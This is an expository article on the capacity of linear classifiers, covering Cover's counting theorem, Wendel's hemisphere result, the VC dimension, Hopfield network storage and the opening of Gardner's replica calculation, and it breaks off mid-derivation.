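# How many examples a classifier can fit perfectly in high dimensions: Cover's counting theorem, Gardner's replica calculation and their extension to neural networks and attention

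## Perfect separation and the ratio of examples to dimensions

A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into classes. For example, it might take a patient's measurements and return "has the disease" or "does not have it". To train a classifier, someone collects examples whose classes are already known and adjusts the rule's parameters until its answers agree with them. The theory of capacity is about how many examples a classifier can match without a single mistake. If each input is a list of d numbers, a training set of n examples is a set of n points in d-dimensional space, each labeled with its class. Suppose a coin toss decides each point's class. When n and d are both large, whether the classifier can fit the training set perfectly depends almost entirely on the ratio n/d. Below a certain value of n/d it can fit nearly every training set, and above that value almost none.

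### Linear classifiers and labelings

The theory starts from the linear classifier, which has a weight vector w, with one weight for each of the d coordinates of the input x, and often an extra number b, called the bias. It computes the weighted sum w·x + b and outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. The points where the sum is exactly zero form a hyperplane, which is a line when d is 2, a plane when d is 3, and in general a flat surface of dimension d − 1. This hyperplane separates the points classified as +1 from those classified as −1. Much of the older literature calls this classifier a perceptron or a linear threshold unit.

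The bias b lets the hyperplane sit anywhere; without it, the hyperplane has to pass through the origin. Grosse, in the lecture notes *Linear Classification*, removes the bias by giving every input an extra coordinate that always equals 1, whose weight replaces b. A linear classifier with a bias in d dimensions is therefore equivalent to one without a bias in d + 1 dimensions. The extra dimension matters a good deal in a drawing on paper but hardly at all when d is in the thousands. Capacity calculations usually leave the bias out, and d then counts every adjustable weight.

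A labeling assigns +1 or −1 to each of n points, so there are 2ⁿ possible labelings. Thomas Cover called a labeling a dichotomy in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964), and many papers still use the term. A labeled dataset is perfectly separable if some setting of the weights classifies every example correctly. For a linear classifier, this means some w and b satisfy y(w·x + b) > 0 for every example x with label y, because the product is positive exactly when w·x + b and y have the same sign.

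Separability can be pictured in the space of inputs or in the space of weights, and the theory uses both pictures. In the space of inputs, a dataset is separable if some hyperplane has all the +1 points on one side and all the −1 points on the other. The online textbook chapter *Linear Separability* gives an equivalent test: the classes are separable if their convex hulls do not overlap. In the plane, the convex hull of a class is the region inside a rubber band stretched around its points. In the space of weights, each point is a classifier, and each training example cuts the space in half, into weight vectors that classify it correctly and weight vectors that do not. The classifiers that fit the entire training set are the weight vectors on the correct side of all n cuts, and the dataset is separable if there are any.

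### Four points in the plane

Four points in the plane, no three of them on a line, have 16 labelings with + and −. The separating line may have a bias. In the first case, the points are the corners of a square. Two labelings give all four corners the same sign, and any line that misses the square produces them. Eight labelings set one corner against the other three, and a line can always cut off a corner. The remaining six split the corners two against two. In four of these, neighboring corners match, and a line through the middle of the square separates the pairs. In the last two, opposite corners match, so one diagonal is + and the other is −.

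No line realizes those last two. In Grosse's proof, the positive points are at (0, 1) and (1, 0) and the negative ones are at (0, 0) and (1, 1). If a line separated them, the segment joining the two positive points would lie entirely on the positive side, and the segment joining the two negative points on the negative side. But the segments cross at (0.5, 0.5), which would have to be on both sides at once. This labeling is called XOR, or "exclusive or", because the label is + when exactly one of the two coordinates is 1.

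Four points with no three in line can also form a triangle with the fourth point inside. Kanade (2018), in the lecture notes *VC Dimension*, gives a labeling of this arrangement that no line can separate, with the three outer points positive and the inner one negative. Reversing all the signs gives another. These are the only two of the 16 labelings that fail, the same number as when the points form a convex quadrilateral, where the failures are the labelings that pair opposite corners.

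| Type of labeling | How many | A line realizes: square | A line realizes: triangle with a point inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four alike | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One against three | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Two against two | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 16 | 14 | 14 |

The total drops only if three or more of the points lie on a line. No straight boundary can separate three such points labeled +, −, + in order, and if all four points lie on one line, only 8 of the 16 labelings are separable. General position rules out these cases. For a classifier with a bias, it requires that no d + 1 of the points lie on a common hyperplane, which in the plane means no three on a line. For hyperplanes through the origin, it requires that every subset of at most d points be linearly independent, so that no point in the subset is a weighted sum of the others. Grosse's dummy coordinate turns the first condition into the second.

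For points in general position, the number of separable labelings depends only on n and d. When the points are not in general position, the number is smaller, as Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) note in *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks*. Cover observed that points drawn independently from a distribution are in general position with probability one if the distribution assigns zero probability to every hyperplane through the origin. Real data may not be in general position. For example, if one measurement is an exact copy of another, every point lies in a lower-dimensional subspace, and the duplicate measurement adds no separable labelings.

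Adding a dimension can make a labeling linearly separable if the new coordinate is not a linear function of the existing ones. Grosse gives each corner of the square a third coordinate, the product of the first two. This coordinate is 1 for the corner (1, 1) and 0 for the other three. A linear classifier with weights 1, 1 and −2 and a bias of −0.5 then fits the XOR labeling. With suitable weights and bias, a linear classifier can fit any of the 16 labelings, because four points that do not lie in one plane are in general position in three dimensions. Capacity therefore depends on the dimension of the space that contains the hyperplane, which need not be the dimension of the raw data. In a neural network, the earlier layers compute the coordinates of this space, called features, and the final linear classifier, called the readout, uses them to classify the examples.

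### Why n and d must grow together

Four points are too few to show a threshold, but twelve show it better. *Linear Separability* tabulates the counts for classifiers with a bias. Twelve points have 4,096 labelings. Lines in the plane can separate 134 of them, and planes in three dimensions can separate 464. The number rises to 2,048, exactly half, in five dimensions and to 2,972 in six. From eleven dimensions on, every labeling is separable.

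For hyperplanes through the origin and n points in general position in d dimensions, all 2ⁿ labelings are separable whenever d is at least n. Fixing n and letting d grow is therefore uninformative, because every labeling eventually becomes separable. Fixing d and letting n grow is also uninformative, because the separable fraction shrinks toward zero. Kanade proves that the number of labelings a linear classifier can realize then grows no faster than a fixed power of n, while the number of possible labelings doubles with each new point.

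In the proportional regime, the number of examples n and the dimension d both grow while their ratio α = n/d, called the load, stays fixed. The separable fraction falls as the load rises, gently when n and d are small and steeply when they are large. Orhan (2014) shows this steepening in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* by plotting the fraction against the load for three values of d. For hyperplanes through the origin, Cover's formula gives the following fractions at two loads.

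| Dimensions | Separable labelings at n = 1.5d | Separable labelings at n = 2.5d |
|---|---|---|
| d = 10 | 91% | 15% |
| d = 100 | more than 99.99% | less than 0.1% |

With ten dimensions, a dataset at the higher load still has a fair chance of being separable. With a hundred, the probability of separability already drops almost abruptly between the two loads. *Fundamental limits of distributed multiclass classification from simple binary decisions* (2026) shows that, at any fixed relative distance from the threshold, the probability that a random labeling is separable tends to 0 or to 1 exponentially fast as the dimension grows. The paper considers a practical system that tells many classes apart by combining linear classifiers, each of which splits the classes at random into two groups. If the dimension is too low, one must try, on average, an exponentially large number of random splits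 before finding one that a hyperplane can realize.

### The definition of capacity

The capacity of a classifier is the load α_c such that, as n and d grow together, the probability that a random dataset is perfectly separable tends to 1 if its load stays below α_c and to 0 if it stays above. Some papers call this the separability threshold or the storage capacity. Others, such as Häberle and Bölcskei, define capacity at finite size as the largest number of points for which at least half of all labelings are separable, for almost every choice of the points. Where the transition is sharp, this number divided by d tends to α_c, so the two definitions agree for large systems.

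In the standard setting, a random dataset consists of points drawn from a simple distribution, such as one with independent, mean-zero coordinates, and each label is a fair coin toss independent of the point. Capacity describes typical datasets drawn this way, so some datasets far below capacity still can't be separated. For example, no linear classifier can fit three points on a line labeled +, −, + in that order.

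Learning theory also uses the VC dimension (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis), which is the largest n for which some set of n points exists whose labelings are all realizable. For a line with a bias in the plane it is 3, because any four points have a labeling that no line can realize. A uniformly random labeling of four points in general position is still realizable with probability 14/16, and capacity is based on this kind of probability. For a linear classifier through the origin, the VC dimension is d, and the capacity corresponds to a larger number of points. Capacity can also be smaller than the VC dimension. Häberle and Bölcskei describe a feature map that leaves most inputs unchanged but sends every input from one region to the origin, where no hyperplane through the origin can classify it. The VC dimension is unaffected, since one may choose points outside the region.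 Their measure of capacity falls to zero, because it has to hold for almost every choice of points.

A small change can misclassify a point that is barely on the correct side of the hyperplane, so many results require a minimum distance from it. Chung (2017), in the thesis *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds*, writes this condition as y(w·x + b)/‖w‖ > κ, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector and κ is the margin. The left-hand side is the distance from the point to the hyperplane, counted as negative if the point is on the wrong side. Dividing by ‖w‖, or equivalently holding it fixed, is necessary because multiplying w and b by ten would otherwise multiply the left-hand side by ten without moving the hyperplane. A larger margin is harder to achieve, so capacity falls as κ rises. With κ = 0, the condition reduces to ordinary separation.

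### What a perfect fit says about new data

Random labels are useful as a baseline for judging a classifier's fit. In *Storage capacity of perceptron with variable selection*, Xu, Ohzeki and Kabashima (2025) explain why in terms of hypothesis testing. Below capacity, a linear classifier would very probably have fitted random labels too, so zero training error is not by itself evidence that the labels have anything to do with the inputs. The baseline changes when a researcher measures many features and keeps the subset that best separates two groups. Xu and colleagues calculate, using a nonrigorous method from physics, that the best subset can separate more randomly labeled points than a subset of the same size chosen blindly. A clean separation found through such a search is therefore weaker evidence than the same separation found without one.

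Perfect separation also doesn't guarantee correct answers on new inputs. In 1964, Cover called a new point ambiguous if one hyperplane that fits the training set puts it on the + side and another puts it on the − side. For example, three training points in the plane have 8 labelings, all separable, and a fourth point is ambiguous for 6 of them. In high dimensions with random labels, a new point is almost certain to be ambiguous at every load below capacity. Cover's analysis excluded data in which each class bunches together, as well as training methods that place the hyperplane midway between the classes. Data with meaningful labels often does bunch this way, and a classifier that fits it perfectly may predict very well, but that depends on the data and the training method and can't be inferred from the perfect fit alone.

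Logistic regression, a standard method that fits a probability for each label, has a finite best fit only if the data are not separable, a known result restated in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026). If a separating weight vector exists, scaling it up always makes the observed labels more probable, so the weights grow without bound. The capacity of a linear classifier therefore also determines when logistic regression has a finite best fit.

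Cover found that capacity to be two examples per dimension by counting the labelings that a hyperplane can realize, in the 1964 report and a better-known paper of 1965. The physicist Elizabeth Gardner reached the same number in a 1987 letter and a longer paper of 1988. She calculated what fraction of all weight vectors fits every example, and the number of examples per dimension at which that fraction vanishes. She was studying memory in networks of model neurons, each of which acts as a linear classifier on the states of the others. Earlier researchers had mostly studied how many patterns one particular learning rule could store. Gardner's calculation, as Mézard (1989) explains in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, gives the capacity of the best possible network, whatever algorithm might find it.

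## Cover's count of separable labelings

Take n points in general position in d dimensions, and classifiers without a bias, whose hyperplanes all pass through the origin. Let C(n, d) be the number of the 2ⁿ labelings that some hyperplane realizes. The function-counting theorem gives this number exactly:

C(n, d) = 2 [binom(n−1, 0) + binom(n−1, 1) + … + binom(n−1, d−1)]

Here binom(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k objects from m, which is zero when k exceeds m. Cover proved the theorem by adding the points one at a time and counting how many separable labelings each new point creates.

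### Adding one point

Suppose a hyperplane separates a labeling of n points, and we add a new point z. At least one of the two labels for z keeps the dataset separable, because z lies on one side of the hyperplane. (If z lies exactly on it, a slight tilt can put z on either side.) For some labelings of the old points, both labels for z work. By Cover's lemma, this happens exactly when some hyperplane that separates the old points passes through z.

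Suppose first that such a hyperplane exists. Its weight vector w classifies every old point correctly and satisfies w·z = 0. For any ε > 0, the weight vector w + εz puts z on the + side, since its inner product with z is ε‖z‖², and w − εz puts z on the − side. Every old point was strictly on its correct side, so both new vectors still classify the old points correctly when ε is small enough.

Conversely, suppose one weight vector fits the old points and labels z as +, while another fits the old points and labels z as −. Any weighted average of the two also fits the old points, because each old point's inner products with the two vectors have the same sign, and so does their average. As the average moves from the first vector to the second, its inner product with z changes continuously from positive to negative, so for some average it is zero. The hyperplane defined by that average passes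 through z and still separates the old points.

It remains to count the labelings of the old points that a hyperplane through z can realize. The weight vector of such a hyperplane is perpendicular to z, so it lies in a space of d − 1 dimensions, and its inner product with an old point depends only on that point's projection into this space. The projections are again in general position. If d − 1 of them were linearly dependent, the same combination of the original points would be a multiple of z, and those points together with z would be d dependent vectors, which general position rules out. The count for the projections is therefore C(n, d−1). That many labelings split in two when z arrives, and the others extend in only one way:

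C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1)

A single point has two labelings, both separable, so C(1, d) = 2 for every d ≥ 1. In zero dimensions no weight vector separates anything, so C(n, 0) = 0. Binomial coefficients solve the recursion because it is the rule for building Pascal's triangle, where each entry is the sum of two entries in the row above. Orhan gets the formula by applying the recursion repeatedly until only single points are left. The first few values are as follows.

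| Points | All labelings | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| n = 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| n = 3 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| n = 4 | 16 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 16 |
| n = 5 | 32 | 2 | 10 | 22 | 30 |
| n = 6 | 64 | 2 | 12 | 32 | 52 |

Separating four points in the plane by lines with a bias corresponds to n = 4 and d = 3, so the formula gives 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 labelings. The recursion gives the same total by adding the 8 labelings of three of the points to the 6 of those labelings that a line through the fourth point can realize. The table's entries at n = 2d are 2, 8 and 32, each exactly half of all labelings.

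### Regions, hemispheres and classifiers

Each point defines a hyperplane in the space of weights, and these hyperplanes divide the space into regions. Each region contains all the weight vectors that produce one particular labeling, so C(n, d) is also the number of regions. *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere* (Cover and Efron, 1967) credits the two- and three-dimensional cases to Steiner, in 1826, and the general case to Ludwig Schläfli, later in the 19th century. Schläfli's argument gets the same recursion by counting regions. The n old hyperplanes cut a new one into C(n, d−1) pieces, and each piece divides one region in two, so the new hyperplane adds C(n, d−1) regions.

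In the early 1960s several researchers, including Winder in a 1962 Princeton dissertation, used this result to count the labelings that a linear threshold unit can realize. In the same year James Wendel published the solution to a seemingly different problem, finding the probability that n random points on a sphere in d dimensions all lie in one hemisphere. A colleague had already found that this probability is 7/8 for four points on an ordinary sphere. Wendel showed that it is C(n, d)/2ⁿ in general.

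The two problems are the same because the test for a correct label, y(w·x) > 0, is equivalent to w·(yx) > 0. Replacing each point x with the signed point yx leaves the positive examples in place and reflects the negative ones through the origin. A labeling is separable exactly when all the signed points lie on one side of some hyperplane through the origin. If reflecting any of the points leaves their distribution unchanged, all 2ⁿ patterns of reflection are equally likely, and C(n, d) of them put all the points on one side of such a hyperplane. This is why the 7/8 for four points on a sphere equals the 14/16 for four points in the plane.

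Cover's 1964 report used the count to derive a capacity of two random patterns per adjustable weight. It describes this result as "verifying experimental work" by Koford and Brown and confirming Koford's conjecture about the average number of patterns a unit can fit. Experimenters had thus found the number 2 before anyone derived it for classifiers.

### A fair coin and the width of the transition

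Dividing C(n, d) by 2ⁿ gives the fraction of labelings that are separable:

C(n, d)/2ⁿ = [binom(n−1, 0) + … + binom(n−1, d−1)] / 2ⁿ⁻¹

A fair coin tossed n − 1 times gives 2ⁿ⁻¹ equally likely sequences, of which binom(n−1, k) contain k heads. The fraction of labelings that are separable is therefore the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in n − 1 tosses. *Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) remarks that this is why the standard limit theorems of probability apply to Wendel's formula. The recursion corresponds to one further toss, where tails leaves the number of heads still allowed unchanged and heads reduces it by one. Wendel noticed the coin-tossing form of the answer but doubted that one could match the geometry to the tosses directly enough to make the formula obvious.

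When n = 2d, there are 2d − 1 tosses, and getting at most d − 1 heads means getting more tails than heads. Because the number of tosses is odd, a tie is impossible, so the probability is exactly 1/2 in every dimension.

The number of heads in n − 1 fair coin flips has mean (n − 1)/2 and standard deviation √(n − 1)/2. For d = 100, the probability that a random labeling is separable equals the probability of getting at most 99 heads.

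| Examples n | Tosses | Average number of heads | Standard deviation | Probability of at most 99 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 149 | 74.5 | 6.1 | 0.99998 |
| 200 | 199 | 99.5 | 7.1 | 0.5 |
| 250 | 249 | 124.5 | 7.9 | 0.0008 |

At 150 examples, the 99 permitted heads are four standard deviations above the average; at 250, they are more than three below it. For large n, the number of heads is approximately normal, so the separable fraction is close to Φ((2d − n)/√n), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The fraction drops from about 84% to about 16% as n goes from 2d − √(2d) to 2d + √(2d). For d = 100, this range is 186 to 214 examples, or loads of 1.86 to 2.14. For d = 10,000, it is about 19,859 to 20,141 examples, or loads of 1.986 to 2.014. The number of examples in this range grows like √d, so its width in load shrinks like 1/√d, and in the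 proportional regime the transition becomes a jump at a load of 2.

Cover also considered examples that arrive one by one with random labels, and let N be the largest number that a hyperplane can fit before one arrives that makes this impossible. N has the same distribution as the number of tosses of a fair coin needed to get d heads, which is a negative binomial distribution. Its mean and median are both 2d, and its standard deviation is √(2d). A classifier with 100 weights can therefore fit 200 random examples on average, with a standard deviation of about 14.

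### Why the positions of the points drop out

The formula gives the same count for any points in general position. The recursive proof establishes this but doesn't make it very intuitive. *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls* (Kabluchko and Tarasov, 2026) gives a more direct reason. They consider every way of reflecting some of the points through the origin, and let the points move continuously. The set of separable labelings can change only when d of the points become linearly dependent, which they call crossing a wall. At an ordinary crossing, as many labelings become separable as stop being separable. Any two arrangements in general position are connected by a path that has only ordinary crossings, so they have the same count.

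This happens with just four points in the plane. Let A, B and C form a triangle, and let D lie just outside side AB, so that the four points form a convex quadrilateral. The two labelings that put A and B in one class and C and D in the other are not separable. When D moves across AB into the triangle, those two labelings become separable by a line between D and AB, while the two labelings that put D alone in one class stop being separable. The number of separable labelings is 14 both before and after the crossing, but it is only 12 when D is on AB, because none of these four labelings is separable then.

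### Testing the premises

When the points are not in general position, as at the moment of crossing, the formula gives only an upper bound. This matters for inputs made of zeros and ones, which are often not in general position. The eight corners of a cube have 256 labelings, and the formula, with n = 8 and d = 4 to allow for a bias, gives 128. Planes can separate only 104, because many sets of four corners lie in a common plane.

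If the points are arbitrary, the labels must be fair, independent coin tosses, so that all 2ⁿ labelings are equally likely whatever the points are. Wendel's version requires symmetry of the points instead of the labels, so the labels may be fixed in advance. In Kabluchko and Tarasov's statement of the theorem, the points need not be independent of one another, provided that reflecting any of them leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

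When neither the labels nor the points have this symmetry, separation can only become easier, at least for examples drawn independently from one distribution. *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser, 2021) cites a 2001 theorem of Wagner and Welzl about signed points whose distribution has a density. Under this theorem, the probability of separability is at least Wendel's value, and equals it only if every hyperplane through the origin has half of the distribution on each side. The paper extends the inequality to all distributions for which the convex hull of d signed points has probability zero of containing the origin.

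Suppose 90% of the labels are +, independently of the inputs. If the input distribution is symmetric about the origin and the classifier has no bias, the signed points have the same distribution as the inputs, so the uneven labels do not change the probability of separability. With a bias, the extra coordinate, which always equals 1, becomes +1 for 90% of the signed points and −1 for the rest. The signed points are then no longer symmetric about the origin, and Wendel's value is only a lower bound. In the extreme case where every label is +, a positive bias fits any number of examples.

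Labelings are also not equally likely when the labels depend on the inputs, since some hyperplane then does better than chance. If the best hyperplane misclassifies a fraction p of the distribution, then by Hayakawa and colleagues' main inequality, the number of examples at which the probability of separability falls to one half is between 1/(2p) and (3d + 1)/p. This range is wide, and sharper thresholds require a more specific model of how the labels arise.

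The count also assumes a margin of zero. A hyperplane can separate two inputs that point in almost the same direction, but both will be very close to it. If the classifier must achieve a positive margin, the count depends on the lengths of the inputs and the angles between them, and the wall-crossing argument no longer applies. Gardner's calculation gives the capacity with a margin for random inputs.

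### Fixed feature maps

Cover noticed that the proof does not require the points to be raw data. Let φ be any fixed rule that turns an input into d numbers, its features, and let the classifier be the sign of w·φ(x). If the feature vectors are in general position, exactly C(n, d) labelings are separable. The boundary is flat in the space of features but can be curved in the space of inputs. For points in the plane, some familiar curves have the following counts.

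| Boundary in the plane | Adjustable weights | Every labeling separable up to | Half of labelings separable at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line through the origin | 2 | 2 points | 4 points |
| Any line | 3 | 3 points | 6 points |
| Circle or line | 4 | 4 points | 8 points |
| Any conic section | 6 | 6 points | 12 points |

General position now depends on the family of curves. For circles, it requires that no four points lie on a common circle or line, and for conics, it requires that no six points lie on a common conic.

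The number of quadratic features grows quickly with the number of inputs. A linear classifier with a bias on 100 inputs has 101 weights and an even chance of separating 202 randomly labeled examples. A quadratic boundary, which adds all squares and pairwise products, has 5,151 weights and an even chance of separating 10,302. Koford observed that the usual training procedure for a linear classifier works unchanged on these features and finds a separating boundary in finitely many steps if one exists.

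In this sense, a linear readout has a capacity of two examples per adjustable weight. The theorem requires the map φ to stay fixed while the readout learns. If training also adjusts φ to suit the labels, the feature vectors depend on the labeling and the theorem doesn't apply.

A feature also adds capacity only if it is not a linear combination of the others. Häberle and Bölcskei apply the theorem to scattering networks, which are convolutional networks with filters chosen in advance, so training changes only the readout. They prove that the capacity, counted in examples, is twice the number of dimensions that the feature vectors span. That number of dimensions can be far smaller than the number of outputs. If the feature vectors span fewer dimensions on some region of inputs with positive volume, the smallest such number determines the capacity.

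One of their examples is a network that splits a signal into frequency bands, squares the magnitude of the result in every band but the lowest, and smooths it. For a signal of 1,000 complex samples and 40 bands of 25 frequencies each, one layer produces 40,000 outputs, of which 39,000 are real and 1,000 complex. The capacity would be 82,000 examples if all these outputs were independent, but their formula gives 2,050 because the smoothing confines each band's output to 25 dimensions, however many samples it consists of. A linear classifier applied directly to the signal's 2,000 real coordinates has a capacity of 4,000. A second layer raises the network's capacity to only 3,844, and further layers add nothing because their outputs are all zero.

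Much of the problem comes from squaring, a polynomial operation that can at most double the range of frequencies in a band. Häberle and Bölcskei show that a nonpolynomial operation, such as taking the magnitude without squaring it, spreads the filtered signal over as many dimensions as the filter's frequencies allow. They therefore recommend nonpolynomial operations and filters whose frequencies do not restrict the output to a small repeating pattern. This analysis uses Cover's count, which was devised for single threshold units, to find where a network's outputs are wasted.

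### Capacity and the VC dimension

The formula shows why the capacity of a linear classifier is twice its VC dimension. When n is at most d, the sum includes every binomial coefficient, so C(n, d) = 2ⁿ and all labelings are separable. At n = d + 1 the sum omits only the last coefficient, which is 1, so C(n, d) = 2ⁿ − 2 and exactly two labelings are not separable. Since the VC dimension is the largest number of points for which every labeling is separable, it is at most d for points in general position.

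No arrangement of d + 1 points in d dimensions lets a weight vector fit every possible labeling. Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so some weighted sum of them is zero with at least one nonzero coefficient. If each point with a nonzero coefficient is labeled with that coefficient's sign, a weight vector that fitted the labels would have a positive inner product with each of those points' terms in the sum. Its inner product with the whole sum would then be positive, which is impossible because the sum is zero.

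With d = 100, a linear classifier can separate all but 2 of the roughly 2.5 × 10³⁰ labelings of 101 points in general position. Those 2 failures fix the VC dimension at 100, but they are too rare for an experiment with random labels to detect. Failures stay rare until n approaches 200, then rise sharply and reach half of all labelings at n = 200.

### Ambiguous new points

The lemma also gives the number of separable labelings that leave a new point ambiguous, meaning that some separating hyperplanes put it in one class and some in the other. These labelings remain separable whichever label the new point gets, so there are C(n, d−1) of them. If all separable labelings of the training set are equally likely, the probability of ambiguity is C(n, d−1)/C(n, d).

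In the proportional regime, this ratio tends to 1 for loads α up to 2 and to 1/(α − 1) for larger loads. The two sums differ only in their last term, binom(n−1, d−1). When α is below 2, that term is a negligible part of the total. When α is above 2, the last terms are the largest, and each is about α − 1 times the one before it, so dropping the last term divides the sum by about α − 1.

| Examples n, with d = 100 | A random labeling is separable | A new point is ambiguous, given a separable labeling |
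|---|---|---|
| 150 | 99.998% | 99.998% |
| 200 | 50% | 89% |
| 300 | about 3 in a billion | 49% |

Ambiguity thus persists well past capacity. Reducing it to 10% takes about eleven examples per dimension, far more than a classifier could fit if the labels were random. Cover concluded that the common belief that a "large number" of training patterns determines the response to new ones is misleading for random labels.

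A point is ambiguous if even one separating hyperplane classifies it differently from the rest. A finer measure would account for how much of the space of weights each answer occupies. Cover and Efron found one relevant average. The C(n, d) regions of solutions together fill the whole space, so the region of a random separable labeling occupies an average share of 1/C(n, d). With d = 100 and n = 200, that is 1 part in 2¹⁹⁹. A few large regions can dominate this average, so it does not determine the size of a typical labeling's region, which is what Gardner's calculation addresses.

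## Gardner's volume and the replica calculation

Gardner began studying the size of a typical labeling's region because of a question about memory. In 1982, John Hopfield proposed a network of N model neurons, each in state +1 or −1. Each neuron updates its state to the sign of a weighted sum of the other neurons' states, and the weights are called couplings. A pattern assigns a state to each neuron, and the network stores a pattern if no neuron changes state once the network is in that pattern. Hopfield used a fixed rule to compute the coupling between each pair of neurons. He multiplied their two states in each pattern, added the products over all patterns, and divided by N.

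Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated how many random patterns this rule can store. Up to about 0.138N patterns, the network has a stable state close to each one, with at most about 1.5% of the neurons wrong, but above that number these states disappear abruptly. The limit for exact storage is much lower, at about N/(2 ln N) patterns. *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory* (1987) gives the same limit if most of the patterns must be exactly recoverable, and half of it if all of them must be. A network of 10,000 neurons can hold about 1,380 patterns approximately, but only about 540 if most must be exact and 270 if all must be.

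Gardner asked how many patterns the network could store with the best possible couplings. Each neuron acts as a linear classifier that takes the other neurons' states in a pattern as input and its own state as the label. The network stores the pattern when every neuron gets its label right. If the coupling from neuron i to neuron j may differ from the coupling from j to i, each neuron's incoming couplings can be chosen independently, so the problem splits into N separate perceptron problems with N − 1 inputs each. A capacity of two examples per dimension then means about 2N patterns, or 20,000 for the network of 10,000 neurons.

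As Györgyi and Reimann describe in *Beyond storage capacity in a single model neuron*, physicists studying Hopfield's network had held the couplings fixed and let the neurons' states vary, whereas Gardner held the patterns fixed and let the couplings vary. The weight vectors thus took the place of the states of a physical system.

### The fraction of weight vectors that fit

Gardner fixed the length of the weight vector, so that only its direction could vary. With |w|² = d, the weight vectors form a sphere of radius √d. The stability of example i is

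Δᵢ = yᵢ w·xᵢ/√d

Since √d is the length of w, this is the signed distance from the example to the hyperplane. The Gardner volume V is the fraction of the sphere on which Δᵢ ≥ κ for every example. In the standard calculation, the coordinates of the inputs are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and the labels are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. Replacing each x with yx leaves the distribution of the inputs unchanged, so all the labels can be set to +1.

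With no examples, V = 1. Each example rules out half of the sphere at κ = 0 and more than half at a positive margin, leaving a cap no larger than a hemisphere. Any intersection of such caps is convex, so the shortest path on the sphere between two solutions consists entirely of solutions. The set of solutions therefore stays connected as it shrinks.

At any fixed positive load, V falls at least exponentially as d grows. *Pseudo quantum advantages in perceptron storage capacity* (Benatti, Gharahi and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the capacity by how fast V decays. Below capacity, V is about e^(φd) for some finite negative number φ. Above capacity, V falls faster than any exponential. The calculation has to find φ and the load at which φ goes to minus infinity.

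### Why the average volume misleads

The average of V over random datasets is H(κ)ⁿ, where H(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds u. For any fixed w on the sphere, w·x/√d is a standard normal variable, so the probability that w classifies a random example with margin κ is H(κ). The n examples are independent, so these probabilities multiply. At κ = 0 the average is 2⁻ⁿ.

The formula 2⁻ⁿ has no threshold. It holds at a load of 1 and also at a load of 10, where almost no labeling is separable. Cover's regions always fill the whole sphere, so the volumes of all 2ⁿ labelings, separable or not, average 2⁻ⁿ. If only a few labelings are separable, the whole average comes from those few, and the others contribute zero.

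Below capacity the average volume is also too large, because rare datasets with unusually big volumes dominate it. Suppose each of 100 examples leaves either 90% or 10% of the remaining volume, with equal probability. Each example leaves half the volume on average, so the final volume averages 0.5¹⁰⁰. But a typical sequence has about 50 examples of each sort, which leaves 0.9⁵⁰ × 0.1⁵⁰ = 0.3¹⁰⁰, smaller by a factor of about 10²². Averaging the logarithm of the volume instead gives the typical value, since the average of ln 0.9 and ln 0.1 is ln 0.3.

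Malatesta (2023), in *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks*, applies this argument to the Gardner volume. V is a product of many random factors, so ln V is a sum of many random terms, and its average describes the typical dataset. Physicists call the average of the logarithm "quenched" and the logarithm of the average "annealed". The annealed value is never smaller than the quenched one, so it gives an upper bound on φ.

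Strictly, the average of ln V is −∞ for every finite d when n exceeds d, because a random dataset then has some chance of being inseparable, which makes V = 0 and ln V = −∞. Below capacity this chance vanishes as d grows, and the physicists' calculation ignores it. A proof has to deal with it, for example by replacing ln V with a finite minimum value whenever it falls below that value.

### Copies of the weight vector

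The average of a logarithm is hard to compute directly. The replica method gets it from averages of powers. Since Vᵐ = e^(m ln V) is close to 1 + m ln V when m is small,

⟨ln V⟩ = lim (⟨Vᵐ⟩ − 1)/m as m → 0

where the angle brackets denote the average over datasets. For a single number the limit is harmless. If V = 0.01, then ln V = −4.605, and (Vᵐ − 1)/m is −3.69 for m = 0.1, −4.50 for m = 0.01 and −4.595 for m = 0.001.

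When m is a whole number, Vᵐ is the probability that m weight vectors, drawn independently from the sphere, all fit the same dataset. These vectors are called replicas. They are independent for a fixed dataset, but averaging over datasets connects them, because replicas that point in similar directions tend to succeed and fail on the same examples.

Two copies are enough to show how this works. Let q = w₁·w₂/d be their overlap, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. At κ = 0, both classify a random example correctly with probability 1/4 + arcsin(q)/(2π), which rises from 1/4 at q = 0 to 1/2 at q = 1. Pairs with a large overlap are therefore much more likely to fit all n examples. They are also rare, since the share of pairs with overlap near q is proportional, to leading order, to (1 − q²)^(d/2). The pairs that contribute most to ⟨V²⟩ maximize

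½ ln(1 − q²) + α ln[1/4 + arcsin(q)/(2π)]

At a load of 1, the maximum is at q ≈ 0.44, whereas two random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular (q ≈ 0). The second moment still gives too much influence to datasets with large volumes, because it weights each dataset by V². Letting m go to zero removes this weighting.

With m copies, there is an overlap q_ab = w_a·w_b/d for each pair. For a single random input x, the m sums w_a·x/√d are jointly Gaussian with variance 1, and the correlation between the sums of copies a and b is q_ab. The probability that all m copies classify the example with margin κ therefore depends on nothing but the overlaps. Let Q be the matrix of overlaps, with ones on the diagonal, and let P(Q) be this probability. As the thesis *Non-equilibrium physics* (2023) points out, every example contributes an identical factor, so n examples contribute P(Q)ⁿ.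 The share of m-tuples with overlaps near Q is proportional, to leading order, to (det Q)^(d/2). The average becomes

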